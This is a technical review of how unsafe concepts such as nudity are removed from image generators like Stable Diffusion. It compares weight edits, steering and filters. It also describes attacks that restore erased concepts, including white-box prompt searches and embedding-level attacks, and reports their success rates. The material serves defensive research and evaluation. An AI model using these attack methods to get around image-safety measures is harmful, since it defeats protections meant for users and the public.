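# Removing unsafe concepts from image generators, compared with other defences, and how their robustness to attack is judged

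## How image generators work and where a defence can act

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most research on attacking and defending such models uses Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone can download. Stable Diffusion learned from more than two billion captioned pictures gathered from the web. Its developers chose to keep those with a warning label, and the model can produce nudity and gore, sometimes from prompts that mention neither. It can also imitate an artist's protected style.

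Concept removal, or concept erasure, changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a given concept, such as nudity, violence, an object or one painter's style. The changed model is called an erased model. Other defences include steering, which leaves the model unchanged but pushes each picture away from the concept during generation, and safety alignment, which trains the model further to favour safe pictures over unsafe ones. Filters block prompts or finished pictures. Researchers test these defences by attacking them and counting how often the concept comes back. How the generator works determines what an attack can exploit and what a defence can do about it.

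### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. A text encoder (CLIP in Stable Diffusion) converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word, together called the prompt's embedding. A denoising network, of a type called a U-Net, generates the image. It works on latents because working on full-size pictures would take far more computation.

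The denoising network learns a single task, which is to estimate noise. Training takes the latent z₀ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The step number t sets how much noise ε is added. The network receives z_t, t and the embedding c of the picture's caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(z_t, t, c). Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², averaged over many pictures and noise levels.

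Generation runs the process backwards:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into c.
2. The program draws a latent of pure random noise.
3. The network estimates the noise in the latent, and the program subtracts a little of it. This step repeats, typically about 50 times.
4. The autoencoder expands the final latent into a picture.

Each random start gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a defence can hold on one start and fail on the next.

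Text enters during step 3, through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the latent yields a query vector, and each word yields a key vector and a value vector. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce them. The layer then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. In words, the layer scores every location against every word, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and gives each location a mixture of the word values in those proportions. For a prompt with a cat and a bird, *A-STAR* (2023) maps these shares and finds that the ones for "cat" are high where the cat appears. Anyone who wants a model to stop responding to a word therefore has an obvious place to start, namely W_K and W_V, through which the text reaches the U-Net.

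Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a transformer in which text and image attend to each other, instead of bringing text in through separate cross-attention layers. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) could not apply most earlier training-based defences to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the pull of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the condition (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random during training, so that the same weights learned to predict noise with a prompt and without one. At each step the program makes both predictions and combines them (leaving out t for brevity):

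ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, with s = 1 + w.) At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect, and a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the model also moves away from the unprompted prediction. A typical setting is 7.5. If the unprompted prediction at one position is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, this setting gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, which increases the difference from the unprompted prediction from 0.1 to 0.75.

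Defenders can easily change the formula, for example by adding a term inside the bracket to steer the image away from nudity. But a defence that only cuts the link between a word and a picture does not change the unprompted prediction, because that prediction uses no words.

### Five places to intervene

The earliest point at which a defence can act is the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a classifier to remove unsafe pictures and then retrained the model, an expensive method whose success depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this version with the unfiltered version 1.4 on four sets of risky prompts. Version 2.1 produced only 2.16% fewer unsafe pictures overall, and it produced more on three of the four sets. The two versions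 also use different text encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

A weight edit changes the weights of the finished model, either by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or by a formula that computes new matrices directly. The aim is usually to make a prompt such as "Van Gogh" produce what "artist" used to produce. "Removal defence" in the narrow sense means a weight edit, although some papers use the term for any defence that suppresses the concept in the picture instead of refusing the request. Safety alignment also changes the weights.

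A defence can also act on the text representation, by retraining the text encoder or by correcting the embedding each time someone enters a prompt. Retraining the encoder also edits weights, so the five places overlap. A defence of this kind can be reused in other generators that share the encoder. Farashah and colleagues retrained the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and loaded them into FLUX.1-dev with no further training. Their detector then found nudity in FLUX's output for 25% of attack prompts on average, down from 66%.

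The fourth place a defence can act is the sampling process, the repeated denoising in step 3. Steering defences change this process, often by altering the guidance formula, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

Last, filters sit outside the model. A prompt filter blocks or rewrites a request before generation, and an image filter checks the finished picture. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, for example, withholds pictures it classifies as explicit. Lists of forbidden words make poor filters. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 prompts likely to give inappropriate pictures. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, but the team's detectors flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them.

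Where a defence acts also determines who can remove it. Chen and colleagues note that users can bypass a defence applied after training by making a simple change to the code, which makes such defences a poor fit for openly released models. The risk is smaller for a company that runs its model behind a web service, because its users can't change the code.

### What attacks vary, and what they can see

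An attack tries to make a defended model generate the unsafe concept. Many attacks vary the wording of the prompt. Others learn a text embedding directly, and this embedding may be one that no real sentence would produce. A third kind uses image inputs, such as a picture submitted for editing or the noise from which generation starts. Relearning attacks change the weights by training an erased model further until it can generate the concept again.

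Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish the two by whether the attacker can access the diffusion network itself. They consider such access rare in practice but essential for stress-testing.

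Six named attacks recur in the literature:

- Ring-A-Bell produces test prompts for a removed concept without using the diffusion model under test.
- P4D (short for Prompting4Debugging) uses feedback from inside the model to find prompts on which a filter or a removal defence fails.
- UnlearnDiffAtk is a white-box test aimed specifically at erased models.
- MMA-Diffusion relies on a stand-in model in place of the target, and covers image editing as well as text prompts.
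- SneakyPrompt is a black-box attack on the filters around a generator.
- FLIRT is an automated red-teaming method in which a language model proposes test prompts and takes earlier results into account.

An attack's name alone does not settle how hard a test is, because the same attack can be run in different ways. Farashah and colleagues use ready-made lists of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D and MMA-Diffusion as their black-box test, then run Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion again in white-box form. Unlike a ready-made list, an adaptive attack adjusts to the particular defence it faces, so a low score against a list is little evidence of how a defence would do against an adaptive attack.

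What the attack varies can matter even more. *VisualErase* (2026) tests STEREO, a weight edit designed to withstand attacks, on removing Taylor Swift's likeness. Six attacks that work through prompts or embeddings all scored 0%, but a seventh, TINA+, which uses no text, scored 94%. An experiment on Van Gogh's style in the same paper suggests why. Retraining only the prompted prediction left TINA+ at 66%, while retraining only the unprompted one brought it down to 2%. TINA+ is better seen as a test of whether a model still holds a concept after erasure than as a forecast of misuse, because a person who already has the weights and a picture of the concept gains little by having the model redraw it.

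### How researchers count

The standard measure is the attack success rate. *EGLOCE* (2026) defines it as the "fraction of adversarial prompts that still produce nude content", and the same measure applies to other concepts. If 12 of 100 attack prompts yield a picture that a detector marks as nude, the rate is 12%. The leak rate is the share of pictures in which the concept appears under ordinary sampling, with no attack. The erasure proportion, which Chen and colleagues use, is the relative drop in flagged pictures against the original model, (N_original − N) / N_original. It is negative if the defence increases the number of flagged pictures.

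A model that drew only grey squares would have an attack success rate of zero, so papers also report how a defence affects image quality and how well images match their prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes two sets of images, usually generated ones and real photographs, through an image-recognition network and measures the distance between the resulting statistics; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing their embeddings; higher is better. Researchers usually compute both on everyday captions from the COCO photo collection. FID values from different set-ups are not comparable. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, the same defended model has an FID of 13.96 on 5,000 captions and 46.50 on 1,000.

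The usual prompt set for unsafe content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues took from a website where Stable Diffusion users share prompts and pictures. They sorted the prompts into seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. *EGLOCE* lists I2P as one of five "adversarial prompt attacks", but the label fits poorly because real users wrote these prompts and nobody optimised them to beat a defence.

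Much of the trouble comes from the detector. NudeNet, the usual choice for nudity, detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers must choose the minimum score and which body parts to count, and their choices vary widely. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets it at 0.8 to offset NudeNet's false positives. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine classes, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four: female breasts, female and male genitalia, and the anus.

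This choice can reverse a ranking. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down NudeNet's finds on I2P by body part, and 485 of the 1,042 finds for its undefended model are armpits. The same breakdown covers UCE, a weight edit, and the medium setting of SLD, a steering defence:

| Classes counted | UCE | SLD, medium |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 646 | 744 |
| The four explicit ones | 326 | 186 |

With armpits and bellies in the total, the weight edit looks better. Without them the steering defence wins easily.

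Replacing the detector altogether has effects of a similar size. Farashah and colleagues looked at FLUX pictures that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks on their defence, and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They rescored the pictures with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that rates a whole image against a safety policy. For undefended FLUX, the attack success rate fell from 67.90% to 11.50% on the MMA-Diffusion prompts and from 72.15% to 46.84% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, so subtracting a constant would not correct NudeNet's results. LlavaGuard may also pass pictures that a person would flag.

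Themes other than nudity need other detectors. Schramowski and colleagues combined NudeNet, set to count only exposed genitalia, with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. They estimate a false positive rate of about 9%. The strongest setting of their own defence scored roughly the same, so their test could hardly distinguish it from a perfect defence.

Detectors can also miss many unsafe pictures. Chen and colleagues had three people label each of 8,015 generated pictures and checked several detectors against the labels. A visual question-answering model found 94.75% of the pictures that people had labelled as horror, a CLIP-based classifier found 48.17%, and MHSC, a purpose-built safety classifier, found 16.04%. Used as the judge, MHSC would miss about five out of six horror pictures from a generator with no defence.

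## Removing a concept by editing the weights

To remove a concept by editing a model's weights, developers choose what the model should produce when someone asks for that concept, then find weights that produce it. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 are often used as baselines in later comparisons. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses fine-tuning. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves an equation, an approach Kim and Qi call closed-form editing. Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure (RECE) applies UCE's equation several times, searching between rounds for what the last round missed.

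### ESD: training against the original model

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. Their aim is to make a picture x less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the probability of the picture under the original model, P(c | x) is the probability that the picture shows c, and η sets the strength of the removal. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole picture. But a diffusion model's noise estimates correspond to the slope of the log-probability, meaning the direction in which a picture would become more or less likely. By Bayes' rule, the slope of log P(c | x) is the slope with the prompt minus the slope without it. The formula therefore turns into a target for the noise prediction:

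target = ε_frozen(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_frozen(z_t, c) − ε_frozen(z_t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the prompt "nudity" now pushes the picture away from nudity. Training works on two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes:

1. The changing copy partly denoises a latent under the concept's prompt.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt.
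3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. A training step moves the changing copy's prompted prediction towards the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. In the earlier guidance example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2 and the prompted one was 0.3. At η = 1, the target for the prompted prediction is 0.2 − 1 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, a guidance scale of 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 from the original model.

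The effect depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the U-Net's cross-attention layers, through which the text enters, while ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net. After ESD-x removes "Van Gogh", the style disappears when the prompt names him, and other painters' styles stay largely intact. ESD-u also removes some Van Gogh-like features from pictures in other painters' styles. This wider effect is a defect when removing an artist's style but useful when removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never mention nudity. On the sexual category of I2P, the set of risky user prompts, a combined NudeNet and Q16 detector flagged 35% of the original model's pictures. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

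Gandikota and colleagues ran their main nudity test on all of I2P. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 after ESD-u, a cut of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on filtered data using 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417 such pictures. The removal was fairly narrow, since erasing "nudity" lowered the share of flagged pictures in the violence category only from 43% to 37%.

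A higher η removes more of the unwanted concept but also does more damage to other images. Raising η from 1 to 3 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 88% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% to 34%.

Erasing descriptions of a concept also partly removes the concept when it is requested by name. Researchers used ESD-x to erase descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that avoid its name, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models.

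### UCE: one equation instead of training

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispensed with training. UCE changes only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. For each concept to erase, with embedding cᵢ, the defender picks a replacement cᵢ*: "art" for a painter's name, or the empty prompt for "nudity". The defender may also list concepts cⱼ to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

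Σ_erase ‖W·cᵢ − W_old·cᵢ*‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the erased word produces the output that its replacement used to produce. The second is small when the preserved words produce what they always did. Since W enters only through squares, the derivative is linear in W, and setting it to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = W_old · (Σ_erase cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_preserve cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_erase cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_preserve cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

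The inverse exists only if the embeddings span the whole embedding space, which a short list of concepts can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add every coordinate axis to the list of directions to preserve. If each axis has weight λ, this adds the penalty λ·‖W − W_old‖², where W_old is the original matrix.

In its original evaluation, UCE cut nudity on I2P by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. It did about as well as ESD-x, which edits the same layers. UCE changed ordinary pictures less than ESD-u did. On everyday captions, the FID between edited and original pictures was 1.82 for UCE and 3.73 for ESD-u. UCE could also remove many concepts at once, erasing 100 artists with little loss of quality. Erasing 500 severely degraded the model, with the CLIP score falling from 31.3 to 21.1 and the FID against real photographs rising from 14.5 to 72.4.

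Other papers' figures for the same method differ from 49%. The reduction is 71% in the RECE paper's count of body parts on I2P and 38% in the *ScaleErasure* count.

### A route the edit leaves open

UCE's objective mentions particular inputs. The concept, however, appears in the picture because of an output, and other inputs may lead to the same output. The smallest possible example has a projection that takes two numbers and returns one. Let W = (1, 1), so that the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. Say that (1, 0) is the embedding of the forbidden word and that an output of 1 makes the concept appear. Erasing the word, with a target of 0 and a penalty weight of 0.1, means minimising

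(W·(1, 0))² + 0.1·‖W − (1, 1)‖²

With W = (w₁, w₂), this is w₁² + 0.1(w₁ − 1)² + 0.1(w₂ − 1)². Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives 2w₁ + 0.2(w₁ − 1) = 0, so w₁ = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The second weight appears only in the penalty term 0.1(w₂ − 1)², which is smallest at w₂ = 1. The edited matrix is therefore about (0.09, 1).

The forbidden word now gives 0.09, so the edited model would pass a test that used only that word. But the input (0, 1) still gives 1. No term in the objective lowers this output, and the penalty preserves it. An attacker who can feed in embeddings directly can use this input immediately, while one limited to text needs a prompt whose embedding is close enough to it.

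### RECE: finding the open routes and closing them

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed that such routes exist in a real model. After UCE had erased "nudity", the word itself produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. The team then looked for an embedding c′ that has the same effect in the edited model as the embedding c of "nudity" had in the original one. Summing over all the key and value matrices Wᵢ, they minimise

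Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ_new·c′ − Wᵢ_old·c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

This problem also has a closed-form solution:

c′ = (λI + Σᵢ Wᵢ_newᵀWᵢ_new)⁻¹ · (Σᵢ Wᵢ_newᵀWᵢ_old) · c

The edited model produced nude pictures again when given c′. RECE then erases c′ with UCE's equation, computes a new c′ for the resulting model, and repeats.

In the small example, with λ close to zero, the search returns c′ ≈ (0.09, 0.99), which is nearly the untouched route (0, 1). Erasing it with the same penalty as before moves W from (0.09, 1) to about (0.01, 0.09). This almost closes both routes, but a projection that is nearly zero also passes on hardly any information about anything else. Real projections have many more dimensions, but the same problem occurs. Gong and colleagues found that erasing c′ without the λ term badly damaged unrelated pictures. The term limits this damage by keeping c′ short, because erasing a shorter c′ changes the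 weights less.

For nudity, the embeddings from the first three rounds still produced nude body parts, but those from later rounds did not. The team stopped after three rounds because erasing an embedding that no longer produces the concept only harms the model.

Gong and colleagues compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two rows of the table give the number of body parts that NudeNet found in pictures generated from I2P prompts. The attack rows give success rates on 143 I2P prompts that had led to clear nudity.

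| | No edit | ESD-u | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts, all classes | 646 | 121 | 186 | 66 |
| Without feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 33 | 75 | 18 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 69.7% | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| P4D | – | 63.4% | 80.3% | 64.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | – | 66.2% | 79.6% | 65.5% |
| Time to edit | – | 3,720 s | 1.2 s | 3.4 s |

RECE clearly does best on ordinary prompts, even when harmless body parts are left out of the count. Ring-A-Bell rarely succeeds against it, but the two white-box attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, still succeed about two times in three. This is probably because RECE blocks one best-matching embedding per round, while these attacks can search for any prompt that works. UCE holds up much better than ESD-u against Ring-A-Bell but much worse against the other two attacks, so the ranking of these two methods depends on which attack is used.

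RECE also removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, a bias that came from the word it erased. When the team prompted the original model with "nudity" alone, NudeNet found 89 female body parts and one male. After the edit, female nudity on I2P fell from 204 body parts to 8, but male nudity fell only from 56 to 10.

Attacking the model during the edit has since spread to fine-tuning, where AdvUnlearn, STEREO and Receler make the attacks part of training.

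### The case for removal

The main argument for editing weights concerns models that anyone can download, because users can delete a filter or the steering code. They can't delete a weight edit in this way, because it changes the same numbers the model uses to generate every other image. The change also remains when people copy the file or run it in other software.

ESD, UCE and RECE also change only the values of existing weights and add no classifier or other component, so generation takes the same amount of compute as before. Editing a model takes very little compute compared with retraining it on filtered data. A developer who discovers a problem after release can prepare a corrected version within an hour by fine-tuning, or within seconds by calculating the new weights with a formula.

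The argument has limits, because an edit protects only the copies that carry it. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have been public for years, so an edit does most good when the developer makes it before the first release. The early claims were also too strong. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". A year later, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, two attacks that rely on such access, brought nudity back on more than 60% of prompts. An edit guarantees only that the user has to do some work to get around it, whereas removing a filter takes a line of code.

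### What happens to related concepts

Concepts share weights, so removing one disturbs others. ESD's own tests on ten object classes showed this early. Each test erased one class and used an image classifier to identify the objects in new pictures. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing "French horn" did the most damage, lowering accuracy on the other classes to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly failed, removing the crosses but leaving the buildings. *CRCE* (2025) attributes the damage to other concepts to ESD's training objective, which involves only the concept to be removed and not related ones.

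UCE seemed to solve this problem. On the same ten classes, it left 2.6% accuracy on the erased class and 79.8% on the others, the latter slightly above the original model's accuracy. Later tests disagree about how far this holds. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that UCE erases objects most thoroughly but preserves other concepts worst, while ESD erases least. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) again find that UCE does less damage to the other classes, with an average loss of 6.7 percentage points against 19.5 for ESD. But UCE's loss varied widely with the class erased. It was zero for "English springer" and 20.8 points for "cassette player".

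These ten classes are also an easy test, because a chain saw has little in common with a parachute. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased single dog breeds and checked the breeds that were supposed to stay. On a scale where the original model scores 100, these were the scores for the remaining breeds:

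| Erased breed | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetick | 67 | 48 | 57 | 73 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 50 | 42 | 49 | 61 |

Even the best of the four lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on other dogs. Removing nudity would probably cause a similar loss on related concepts, such as swimwear, classical sculpture or medical illustration, although the experiment did not test them.

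Zhang and colleagues explain why a preservation list does not prevent this in UCE. Least squares spreads its error over all the terms, just as a line of best fit misses most of the points it runs between. They prove that if a preserved embedding overlaps with the erased one, it must change by at least a fixed fraction of the change in the erased one. In the small example, suppose a harmless concept has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its output is 1.4 with the original W = (1, 1) and about 0.67 with the edited W = (0.09, 1). This drop of 0.73 is 0.8 times the erased word's drop of 0.91, because the harmless concept's embedding has a component of 0.8 in the forbidden direction.

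### Edits from 2026

Recent work on weight edits has focused on this collateral damage. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), most earlier methods encourage preservation by adding terms to the objective, although the form of the edit could enforce it. Double projection, Zhang and colleagues' method, enforces it by allowing only changes ΔW for which ΔW·cⱼ = 0 for every preserved embedding cⱼ. Within that limit, it moves the erased concept to its replacement. The edit is again given by a formula that takes seconds to compute.

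On Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projection reduced accuracy on the erased objects to 0.8% and lowered accuracy on the other objects by 2.4 points. The corresponding figures for UCE were 7.8% and 6.7 points. Double projection still affects the other objects because its guarantee covers isolated embeddings, whereas in a real prompt the text encoder mixes each word with its position and its neighbours.

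Preserving a neighbouring concept exactly can, at least in principle, strengthen the routes to the erased concept that remain open. If the small example must keep the output of (0.8, 0.6) at exactly 1.4 while sending (1, 0) to zero, the only solution is W = (0, 2.33). The second route, (0, 1), then gives more than twice its original output. The example has only two dimensions, whereas a real embedding has hundreds and may allow other solutions. The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues concern objects and styles under ordinary prompts, so they do not show whether the method resists attack.

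Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both side effects and attacks in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*. Their method, OCE, multiplies each projection matrix by a rotation, whereas UCE adds a correction to it. A rotation changes the direction of the weight vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. The team chose rotation after a small experiment with the concept "cat". Halving the weights hardly affected the pictures, a slight rotation of the whole matrix changed what they showed, and rotating each vector separately ruined their quality. OCE is therefore meant to change the vectors' direction, which seems to carry the concept, and preserve the rest of the geometry.

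The difference shows when many concepts are erased at once. Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and used a face recogniser to check for them and for 100 others who were supposed to stay. In the original model's pictures, the recogniser identified 99% of the first group and 98% of the second. After UCE, it identified 59% and 77%, so the edit left many erased faces recognisable and damaged some that should have stayed. After RECE, the figures were 0% and 22%, so most of the faces meant to stay were lost too. After OCE, they were 3% and 94%. RECE had done the least damage of the four methods when erasing a single dog breed, so its side effects evidently grow quickly with the number of concepts erased.

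For nudity, Sun and colleagues measured how often NudeNet flagged a picture. They ran OCE alone and with a find-and-close loop taken from RECE:

| | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 52% | 63% | 98% |
| UCE | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| RECE | 14% | 20% | 18% |
| OCE | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| OCE with the loop | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The loop costs little here. The FID on everyday captions rises from 38.3 to 39.7, and UCE's is 38.6.

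These edits are harder to apply to newer generators, which lack the layers they were designed for. FLUX also predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the latent from noise towards a picture) rather than the noise itself. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests for that reason, though *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline that rewrites ESD's objective for velocities. UCE transfers more easily because its equation fits any linear projection, so *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps it as a baseline. *Empty SPACE* (2026) develops a version of UCE that yields a sparse matrix. UCE is less effective on FLUX, however. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the embedding layers, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 24% of pictures on average, and in 63% for churches and 76% for golf balls. Double projection brought the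 average down to 1%.

OCE also runs on FLUX. On Stable Diffusion, its scores of 1% and 0% are the best of any closed-form edit in these tests. However, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell both construct their prompts without using the defended model. RECE also did well against Ring-A-Bell in its original tests, but attacks with access to the model's internals still succeed against it about two times in three.

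## Steering the picture without changing the weights

ESD trains a model to match the guidance formula with its sign reversed. A steering defence makes a similar reversal each time someone generates a picture, without changing the weights. The concept therefore stays in the model, and most steering defences rely on this because they use the model's prediction for an unsafe text to work out which direction to avoid.

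### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

The simplest kind of steering is a negative prompt, a text that describes what should not appear. Ordinary guidance starts from the unprompted prediction and moves towards the prompted one. With a negative prompt, the prediction for the unwanted text takes the place of the unprompted one:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, c_S) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, c_S)]

Here c is the embedding of the user's prompt and c_S is the embedding of the unwanted text. The formula pushes every part of the picture away from c_S at every step, even when the picture was not moving toward it.

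Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published together with the I2P prompts, is more selective. It keeps the unprompted prediction and subtracts a safety term γ inside the bracket:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε_θ(z_t, c_S) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

The unwanted text is a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "theft". The factor μ switches the term on or off separately for each number in the latent. It is zero unless the prompted prediction minus the unsafe one is below a threshold λ. Where the term is on, μ = min(1, s_S · |ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, c_S)|), with s_S setting the strength. (The printed formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper's text describes a cap at 1.)

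In the earlier guidance example, the unprompted prediction was 0.2, the prompted one was 0.3, and a scale of 7.5 gave 0.95. Suppose the prediction for the unsafe list is 0.32. SLD's medium setting uses a threshold λ of 0.01 and a scale s_S of 1,000. The difference, 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02, is below the threshold, so the safety term switches on and μ reaches its cap of 1. Then γ = 0.32 − 0.2 = 0.12, and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.05. If the prediction for the unsafe list were 0.25 instead, the difference of 0.05 would be above the threshold and the result would stay at 0.95.

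Two further controls, warm-up and momentum, affect timing. During warm-up the program leaves the safety term out so that the picture's layout can form first. Momentum then adds a share of the earlier safety terms to the current one. If the safety term would otherwise stay constant from step to step, momentum eventually doubles it at the strong and max settings.

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for every I2P prompt and counted those that Q16 or NudeNet flagged:

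| Setting | Warm-up steps | s_S | λ | Flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |

On a prompt that leads to nudity, SLD's medium setting might add a bikini and its strong setting something closer to a dress. Stronger settings worsen FID, but about 63% of participants in a user study judged SLD's pictures at least as good as the original model's.

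The paper describes negative prompting as less effective than SLD, but this is true only of SLD's strong and max settings. The medium setting does no better than a negative prompt, though it changes the picture less and leaves the negative prompt free for users, who rely on it for ordinary work.

At the max setting, SLD loses much of its selectivity. The threshold of 1 exceeds almost any difference between two predictions, so μ is close to 1 nearly everywhere. Without momentum, the formula becomes ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, c_S)], which is the negative-prompt formula with a different starting point. This fits the team's observation that the max setting often behaves like a negative prompt. Momentum strengthens the push and probably accounts for much of the gap between 9% and 18%.

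Few I2P prompts mention the unsafe content they lead to, and attackers may deliberately avoid mentioning it. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) strengthens negative prompts against attacks of this kind.

### SAFREE: changing the prompt's embedding

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, moved most of the work from the noise prediction to the text. Their method compares the prompt with a list of unsafe phrases chosen by the user:

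1. The embeddings of the unsafe phrases form the columns of a matrix C. The matrix P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace that these phrases span.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word), the program averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace. If the distance is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens, leaving the token out makes the prompt noticeably safer, and the program flags it.
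3. The program replaces each flagged embedding p with P_I(I − P_C)p. The factor I − P_C removes the unsafe part, and P_I keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings. Other tokens stay as they were.
4. The program uses the new embeddings only up to step t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)), where p_proj is the projected prompt. This gives 5 if the projection changes nothing and about 7 if it turns the prompt through a right angle.
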